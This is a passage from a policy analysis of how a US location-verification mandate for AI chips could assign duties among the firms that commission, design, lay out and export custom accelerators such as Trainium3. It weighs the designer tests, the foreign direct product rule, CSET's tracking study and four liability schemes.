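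More recent deals could raise the same problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* that the chips would draw partly on technology from Alphawave, a design partner that Qualcomm had bought. One source said the talks were about video processors. In October, TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest customer for custom chips, after Google. Neither deal was final when these reports appeared.

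Qualcomm and MediaTek were both on BIS's first list of approved designers. If they count as the designers of ByteDance's chips, their datasheets can rebut the presumption that the chips are controlled. ByteDance's own datasheet can't rebut it if ByteDance is the designer.

TSMC appears unwilling to rely on the company name on an order. On November 20, the day after BIS's new rule took effect, The Straits Times published a Reuters report, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), on guidance that TSMC had issued in response to the rule. TSMC now examines customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes, even when the order comes through an intermediary in Taiwan or the United States. It is unclear whether TSMC would treat MediaTek as an intermediary for ByteDance or as a designer in its own right.

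The question may also become less urgent. *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (The News International, 2026), also citing Reuters, reported in December that ByteDance and Tencent were expected to prioritize Chinese chips in their 2027 budgets.

### How far US law reaches a Taiwanese partner

If Alchip or MediaTek counts as the designer under the test, the United States has to impose a duty on a company in Taiwan. Its main tool for doing so is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

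In the first of the rule's two steps, BIS looks at how a product was made. The rule can cover a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. TSMC's factories meet the second condition because, as *Further Chip Restrictions on China* explains, they use equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. A chip with no American parts can therefore still be subject to US controls.

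BIS then looks at what the product is and where it is going. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies to every destination. The November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster, even though it withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule. This scope gives BIS jurisdiction over the chip and lets it require a license for the destinations and users it chooses, but not every shipment needs one.

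None of this depends on who designed the chip. A Trainium3 made by TSMC is under US control whether Amazon or Alchip designed it, and the license requirement applies to the company that ships it.

BIS can also stop a particular partner from shipping a particular accelerator without writing a new general rule. Under a power it spelled out in January 2025, it can notify an individual company that foreign-made items are subject to US rules and need a license. Senior officials can give this notice orally, as long as a written notice follows within two working days.

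TSMC responded quickly to the November rule by ordering a halt to affected Chinese orders on processes of 16 nanometers and below unless the customers obtained US licenses. The customers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, provided their chips have no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The Straits Times also cites a Financial Times report that Samsung had suspended some shipments.

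In that case, US rules stopped Taiwanese and South Korean companies from making or shipping chips, which is different from ordering a foreign company to build something. In the foundry rule, BIS cites the Export Control Reform Act as its authority to list controlled items, require licenses and prohibit unauthorized shipments. The act also allows "any other action necessary" to carry it out, as long as no other law forbids the action. That phrase is broad, but the specific powers listed with it are mostly about controlling goods and informing the public, so a court would probably be reluctant to read it as allowing BIS to order Alchip to redesign a chip in Taipei.

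BIS can still get much the same result by putting a condition on exports. If no covered chip may leave Taiwan without a governance feature, a company that wants to sell chips abroad has to make sure its chips have one. The June amendment works this way, applying its requirement when someone exports a product or moves it abroad. The reported ByteDance chip suggests that such conditions can influence a design, because the companies apparently meant to keep it within US limits from the start.

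A condition puts pressure first on the shipper, which may not be the designer. When Amazon orders the Mariana version of Trainium3 directly from TSMC, Alchip has no chips to ship. If BIS stopped the shipments, Amazon would lose its chips, while Alchip might already have collected its design fees. BIS also controls some technology for covered chips, so the layout file could need its own license if it was subject to US rules. But blocking the file would hurt Amazon at least as much as Alchip.

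Commerce has harsher options for companies that break the rules. BIS warned in November that if foreign companies were involved in evading its new controls, it could add them to the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. It also threatened measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion. A design partner that lost access to American chip-design software would be in serious trouble. But BIS threatened these measures in response to evasion, and they would be much harder to justify against a partner that merely followed its American customer's specification.

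The June amendment would also require Commerce to recommend to Congress whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under looser export controls. A Taiwanese partner might find that prospect more persuasive than the threat of a penalty, because looser controls would give its customers a larger market.

The amendment's waiver reflects the limits of this power. Commerce could waive the requirements if enough foreign chips fell outside them that the rules unduly burdened US competitiveness, among other conditions. A chip that a Chinese foundry makes for use in China may never pass through a company willing to enforce US rules.

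For the Google and Amazon programs, the specification and key tests are more practical because they place the duty on American companies, which Congress could regulate directly without relying on blocked shipments. Under the layout test, the government would have to pressure Alchip and hope it could persuade Amazon. The layout test has the advantage for a ByteDance chip designed by Broadcom, because Broadcom is the American company.

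### Avoiding the duty by restructuring the work

Under the code test, a commissioning company that writes its own RTL code could escape the duty by handing over a specification instead and letting its partner write the code. The company would lose detailed control of the logic and depend more heavily on its partner, which is a lot to give up to avoid a location check that may cost less than $1 million in firmware. Google has lately moved in the opposite direction by taking on the compute die of the TPU 8t.

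Under the layout test, many commissioning firms would be free of the duty without changing anything, because they already pay a partner to produce the layout. Yet these firms can do more about the feature than their partners can. A partner could pass the duty back only by giving up the layout work, which is a large part of the business for a company like Alchip.

Under the specification test, Google is the designer of the TPU whether it gives its partner a few pages of requirements or a finished layout, because in both cases Google decides what the chip must do.

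Splitting the chip into dies is a more realistic method, since companies already do this for engineering reasons. An accelerator might have two compute dies and an I/O die, each designed by a different partner. Under the code and layout tests, each partner would be the designer of its own die, but none would be the designer of the accelerator. The I/O die's designer could also argue that its die isn't a covered chip because it does almost no AI computing.

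A designer-based mandate could treat the whole package as the product, as the foundry rule does when it counts transistors. Transistor counts can be added across dies, but the dies may have different designers, so the rule would also need a test that identifies one designer for the whole package. The specification test usually does, because someone has to decide what the dies must do together. The key test does too, if one root of trust signs for the package.

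The easiest changes involve only paperwork. Amazon already buys Trainium3 under two supply arrangements, so under the order test it could choose which company counted as the designer of each batch. A company could also put its signing keys in a foreign subsidiary with little effect on its engineers. It would be more reluctant to give a partner real control of the firmware in its own data centers, so the key test is harder to avoid than the order test.

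A mandate could deal with subsidiaries by treating a corporate group as one company. BIS does something similar when it considers where a designer's ultimate parent is headquartered. The June amendment has no such provision for designers.

A customer could evade the specification test by hiding its role. A shell company could sign the specification, or the partner could list the chip in its catalogue as a merchant chip even though it has only one buyer. The Sophgo affair suggests that a foundry can make a chip for some time without learning who it is really for. A regulator would have to find out who paid the engineering fees, whose engineers approved the specification, and who could block sales to other customers.

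A hidden customer may also have innocent reasons for working through a partner. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, reported that ByteDance was working with Qualcomm on a processor partly to help secure foundry capacity. Securing capacity is a normal commercial motive, and an ordinary CPU wouldn't be a covered chip.

The specification test is the hardest of the five for a large American cloud company to avoid, provided that the rule treats the whole package as one product and a corporate group as one company. Google, for example, could avoid it only by giving up decisions about what its own accelerators do, and then it would have little reason to commission them. The layout test is more reliable when a customer is willing to hide its identity, because the foundry can usually identify the company that produced the layout file even when it doesn't know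 who will use the chips.

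## Ways to assign the duty among several firms

Under a designer test, one firm bears the whole duty. Lawmakers could instead hold several firms jointly liable, divide the duty into tasks for different firms, or place it on whichever company exports the chip, regardless of who designed it. Under any of these approaches, someone must add the circuit or firmware, know where each chip should be, run the checks, and tell the government when a chip goes missing.

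### What the CSET study recommends

The most detailed advice on those later jobs is in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The study compares five kinds of location check: physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and timing its replies to trusted servers, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. The study judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

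The periodic attestation that Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would allow isn't among CSET's five methods, and it would probably fail on verifiability.

The main study compared pings with inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. A companion piece from CSET still recommends a small number of inspections alongside a ping system, and the main study proposes using them to investigate leads.

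A result that holds in every scenario considered still depends on the choice of scenarios, and custom accelerators may be a special case because one company can keep so many of them in one place. If it cost $20,000 to inspect a building with 40,000 chips, that would be 50 cents per chip. Inspecting the same number of GPUs scattered among hundreds of small buyers would cost far more.

CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". The server network is the easiest part to price. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, which criticizes the Chip Security Act, the CSET study considers 39 to 500 landmark servers. At Avellar and Grunewald's assumed $25,000 per server, the smallest network would cost $975,000 a year. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also identifies costs within each company, such as audits, export paperwork,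 incident planning, and coordination among lawyers, engineers and sales staff. Companies can share the servers, but if several have duties for the same chip, each will have its own internal costs.

CSET would at first let each responsible company choose its method, and BIS could require particular methods after a test period. But CSET wants a single entity to know where each chip should be and to verify its location, even if the chip changes hands several times. This matters because, according to Feldgoise, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each of them could truthfully say that the chip was fine when it left.

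The study names BIS, the chip designers, and trusted third parties as candidates for this role. It separately recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

BIS could cover every company's chips, but CSIS considers it too small and poorly equipped for the monitoring it already has to do. A third party would hold records of where much of the world's AI computing power is located, which would make it a target for spies. The designer is a natural choice for an Nvidia GPU. For Trainium3, "the chip designers" could mean Amazon, which knows where its servers are, or Alchip, which has no reason to know. CSET's summary doesn't address this ambiguity. The chain of resellers that Feldgoise describes is typical of merchant chips, but a Trainium chip that stays with Amazon has no resellers.

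According to the R Street Institute, CSET's study compared signing the chip's replies in software, firmware and hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure option, while hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware. Firmware signing needs a secure enclave for the chip's keys, which not every covered chip has. If Trainium3 lacks one, Amazon couldn't add it to finished chips, whichever firm had the duty.

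The R Street Institute objects that a network path into the enclave would expose the data it protects, and that attackers could overload the landmarks or manipulate network delays. This probably overstates the risk to the enclave, because the host machine can relay the messages and the enclave only has to sign a number. But any code that accepts outside input can have flaws. A law should therefore also specify who must repair the feature if it proves insecure, and that has to be a firm that can sign new firmware.

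### One firm named in the law

The simplest scheme makes one company responsible for each chip and lets it organize the others. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, does this for the security of digital products. It places the duty on the "manufacturer", which can be a company that markets a product under its own name or trademark even if it had others design, develop or make it. The manufacturer must exercise due diligence over components from outside suppliers and give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

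A similar US rule would make Amazon responsible for Trainium3, since Amazon gives the chip its name and has Alchip lay it out and TSMC make it. Amazon would pay for the feature first and could then bargain with Alchip over the cost of any extra layout work. The regulator could fine only Amazon. Alchip would have to give Amazon test results showing that the root of trust still worked in the finished layout. Amazon would give the chips' public keys and intended locations to whoever kept the register.

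The comparison fails because of the word "markets". The EU act covers products that a company makes available on the market, which means supplying them to someone for distribution or use. Amazon rents out computing time and keeps the chips, so it could argue that it has never supplied a Trainium to anyone. A US law that copied the definition could therefore miss most custom accelerators, though it would cover the Ironwood racks that Broadcom sells to Anthropic. Even for those racks, it is uncertain which company would be responsible, because Broadcom sells them but Google owns the TPU name.

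EU lawmakers used broader wording in the AI Act. A "provider" can be a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. A chip law could likewise apply to any firm that has a covered chip made, whether to sell or to use itself.

Naming one firm also works badly when that firm is beyond the regulator's reach, as ByteDance would be. For foreign products, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires importers to check that the manufacturer has met its obligations before they put the product on the EU market. A US export rule could not rely on importers in this way, because they would be in places where US officials have less power. The nearest substitute would be an American design partner such as Broadcom, whose duty would apply only when the commissioning firm is beyond BIS's reach.

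### Joint liability of all designers

Under joint liability, each firm that designed a substantial part of a chip would be responsible for the whole duty. If a Trainium3 lacked a working feature, BIS could pursue Amazon, Alchip or both, and the companies would divide the cost between themselves. The government wouldn't need to choose among the five tests, though it would still have to exclude minor contributors such as suppliers of IP blocks.

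The scheme works best when one of the designers is hard to punish. In the reported ByteDance project, BIS could hold Broadcom responsible even if ByteDance had written the specification and much of the code. Broadcom would then have a good reason to ask for the feature before it accepted the work.

The scheme looks less fair for an American program. Civil fines under the Export Control Reform Act, which would apply to breaches of the June amendment, can reach $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Amazon shipped $10 million worth of Trainium3 chips without the feature, the fine could reach $20 million. If Alchip had earned $200,000 in design fees on those chips, it could be fined 100 times what it earned. Alchip would presumably charge more for the work or require Amazon to cover any fine. Amazon would pay in either case, and there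 would be legal costs as well.

Each designer would want to know what the others had done, to protect itself. Alchip would want proof that Amazon had installed firmware that responds to the landmarks, and it might also want to know where the chips were. Amazon has good reasons not to tell an outside company the layout of its data centers, but without that information Alchip would be liable for events it couldn't see.

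Joint liability could also leave a task undone. Amazon might expect Alchip to test the root of trust in the final layout, while Alchip expects Amazon's engineers to catch any fault. The government could fine both companies afterward, but the chips would already be in service. The scheme also wouldn't deal well with a firm that isn't a designer, such as a contractor that runs the data center and blocks the landmarks' messages.

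### Duties divided by function

The third option gives each company a duty for the work it does. For Trainium3, the division might look like this.

| Task | Likely firm | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Include a root of trust in the logic | Amazon | Design records and simulation results |
| Preserve it in the layout | Alchip | Checks that the layout matches the netlist |
| Write the keys | The factory, on instructions that probably come from Amazon | A complete list of the chips' public keys |
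| Sign and update the firmware | Probably Amazon | A version that answers the landmarks |
| Keep the checks running | Amazon, as data center operator | An open network path and records of moves |
| Report missing chips | Amazon, as data center operator | Prompt notice to BIS |

Each firm pays for its own part and can be fined only for its own failure. This is fairer to Alchip than joint liability, but the regulator has to understand how the companies divided the work, and they may divide it differently for the next chip.

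The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, read the 2025 bill as a simple version of this scheme, in which US manufacturers would equip the chips and the companies authorized to export them would notify BIS of problems. The bill did require those exporters to report problems, but it did not specify who must equip the chips, and TSMC physically makes nearly every custom accelerator.

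US medical device rules divide the work more carefully. Under part 807 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that develops a device's specifications must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even if another company manufactures the device, and the contract manufacturer must register too. Both are manufacturers under part 820, which covers quality systems, but a firm that performs only some of the regulated operations has to meet only the requirements for those operations. Since February 2026, part 820 has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, under which a company remains responsible for processes it outsources and must have written quality agreements with the suppliers.

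This is close to what a chip regulator would want. Amazon would register as the specification developer, and Alchip would register for the layout. The regulator would know about both firms before any problem arose, and neither could claim to be only a customer or a contractor.

But the registration rules apply to devices for commercial distribution, and part 807 excludes a company's internal transfers, including those between a parent and its subsidiaries. Amazon moving a Trainium server from one unit to another looks like such a transfer, so copying the medical rule would exempt the most typical custom accelerators. Users' incentives also differ. A hospital that notices a faulty device has every reason to complain, whereas a data center operator may be content with a chip that doesn't report its location.

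Car safety has the most practical model for passing information between companies. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a development interface agreement when a customer and a supplier share development work. The agreement states who performs each safety activity, who is responsible on each side, and which documents the companies will exchange. Amazon and Alchip could use a similar agreement to set out who supplies the root of trust, who tests it after layout, who receives the list of keys, and who must be told about a fault. They could do so even if Amazon never sold the chip, because the agreement covers development.

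This approach is weaker once the chip is installed. A carmaker wants its brakes to work because it faces recalls and lawsuits if they don't, but Amazon gains much less from a feature that lets a regulator check on it. ISO 26262 is also a voluntary standard. Customers usually enforce it through their contracts, and no regulator can fine a company for a poor agreement. When the firm that commissions a chip also operates it, there is no later customer to enforce the standard, so BIS would have to require the agreement and be able to inspect it.

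Even with good agreements, a functional scheme can fail if nobody handles a step between two tasks. For example, the factory might write a valid key that nobody enters in the register. The chip would then have no recognized identity, even if Alchip's layout and Amazon's firmware were correct. To prevent this, one firm should have to show that the whole feature works before the chips leave the factory. For Trainium3, Amazon would be the most sensible choice.

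### A duty on the exporter alone

The last scheme places the duty on the exporter alone and doesn't mention designers. The exporter must ensure that every covered chip it ships has a suitable mechanism, and it gets the help it needs through contracts with its suppliers and customers. The exporter pays first and is the only company BIS can fine. Suppliers have no duty to the government, but the exporter can sue them for breach of contract if they fail to deliver.

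Nvidia is already passing some of the work along its supply chain. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reported that the company is requiring foreign cloud operators to run its Fleet Intelligence software and will send inspectors to check the chips on site. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had similarly recommended that chip companies strengthen their own checks and impose the same requirements on distributors.

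Nvidia can do this because many customers want its chips and it supplies the software itself. Other exporters have less leverage. A small server maker exporting Trainium servers under a contract with Amazon, for example, could hardly insist that Amazon change its firmware. The exporter also needs the right circuits in the chip before tape-out, which may be a year or more before anyone knows which company will export the chip.

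Supporters of the Chip Security Act also differ in how they describe what the exporter must report. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) says in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that companies would notify Commerce when an exported chip's location changes or the chip turns up somewhere other than the place in the license application. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, says that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The May 2025 bills are closer to the Action Fund's description. If Amazon moved 1,000 chips between two of its foreign data centers, FAI's version would require either 1,000 notices or one covering all the chips, while the Action Fund's would require none.

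Under the Action Fund's version, no one outside the exporter would routinely know where a chip should be. That protects the companies' secrets, but it is hard to combine with CSET's single entity unless the exporter remains that entity for the chip's whole life. The register also needs to name the chip's owner and operator, because location alone doesn't show who controls it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that a chip in a Singapore server could belong to a regional cloud run by Google or Microsoft, or be controlled by a Chinese shell company.

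The biggest gap in making exporters responsible comes after a chip is resold or moved. An exporter that sold the chip two years ago may have lost contact with the buyer, or may have been a shell company that no longer exists. CNAS suggested that BIS require notice of exports, reexports and ownership transfers, which would make sold chips much easier to track. If a company keeps its chips, their ownership never changes, so BIS would be notified only when they crossed a border. Making the exporter responsible otherwise suits unsold chips, because Amazon would be the exporter, owner and operator and could not blame a customer for losing a chip.

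### A missing Trainium

Suppose Alchip lays out a Trainium3 for Amazon. Amazon buys the chip directly from TSMC, has it built into a server, and ships the server to its own data center in Malaysia. The shipment can use the November 2026 rule's exclusion for American companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the company that ships the chip must report it, so BIS should have a record. Two years later a technician removes the chip for repair, and a stock count shows that it never reached the repair shop.

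The landmarks would detect only that the chip had stopped replying, which also happens when a chip breaks or Amazon switches it off. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so silence doesn't prove that a chip is missing. A thief could keep the chip off any network that reaches the landmarks. To find the loss quickly, someone would have to check the silent chip against the repair records, which only Amazon has.

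Whether anyone violated the duty to provide a feature depends on whether the chip's key and firmware worked. If they did, nobody broke that duty, and Amazon's main legal risk is that it reported the loss late. Alchip's layout is irrelevant in that case. If the key never worked, someone also failed to provide the feature, and who is responsible depends on which of the four schemes applies.

| Scheme | Who must report the loss | Who can be fined if the key never worked | How the case could slip through |
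|---|---|---|---|
| One named firm | Amazon | Amazon | The law covers only chips that a company markets |
| Joint liability | Amazon and Alchip | Either or both | Alchip doesn't know that the chip is missing, and neither firm reports it |
| Division by function | Amazon, as operator | Whichever firm caused the fault | No duty covers chips on their way to repair |
| Exporter alone | Amazon, if it shipped the server | The exporter | A server maker was the exporter, and its duty ended on delivery |

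The first row assumes the law names the commissioning firm. If Congress used the layout test instead, Alchip would have to report the loss of a chip from a building it can't enter. Alchip would learn of the theft only if Amazon told it, and Amazon would have no duty to do so.

Functional division gives investigators the most to examine. They could check whether Amazon's logic contained the root of trust, whether Alchip's layout preserved it, and whether the factory's list included the chip's key. This inquiry would be slow and expensive for one missing chip, but it makes more sense if a whole batch turns out to have no valid keys.

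Under the exporter scheme, who bears the duty depends largely on whom the paperwork names as exporter. If this were one of the chips that Alchip buys from TSMC, Alchip might be the exporter on an early leg and Amazon on the last, to Malaysia. A rule that binds whoever makes the latest shipment would usually apply to Amazon, unless a server maker ships the finished machine.

Amazon never sold the chip, so it is also unclear what "value of the transaction" BIS would use to calculate the fine. BIS could use the declared value of the shipment, but for a single accelerator, the fixed maximum of $300,000 would probably exceed twice that value.

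In this case, only Amazon could have discovered and reported the loss promptly, and probably only Amazon could have repaired faulty firmware. Naming Amazon as the responsible firm therefore has little downside, provided the law covers chips that a company makes for its own use. Amazon can assign the layout work to Alchip in a written agreement.

If Amazon sold the server to a Brazilian company before the chip disappeared, the duty to report the loss should pass to the buyer, which would be the first to know. Amazon should keep the duty to maintain the feature, since it might still hold the firmware key. BIS or a certified third party would need to record the handover, or each company could claim that the other was responsible for the chip when it went missing.
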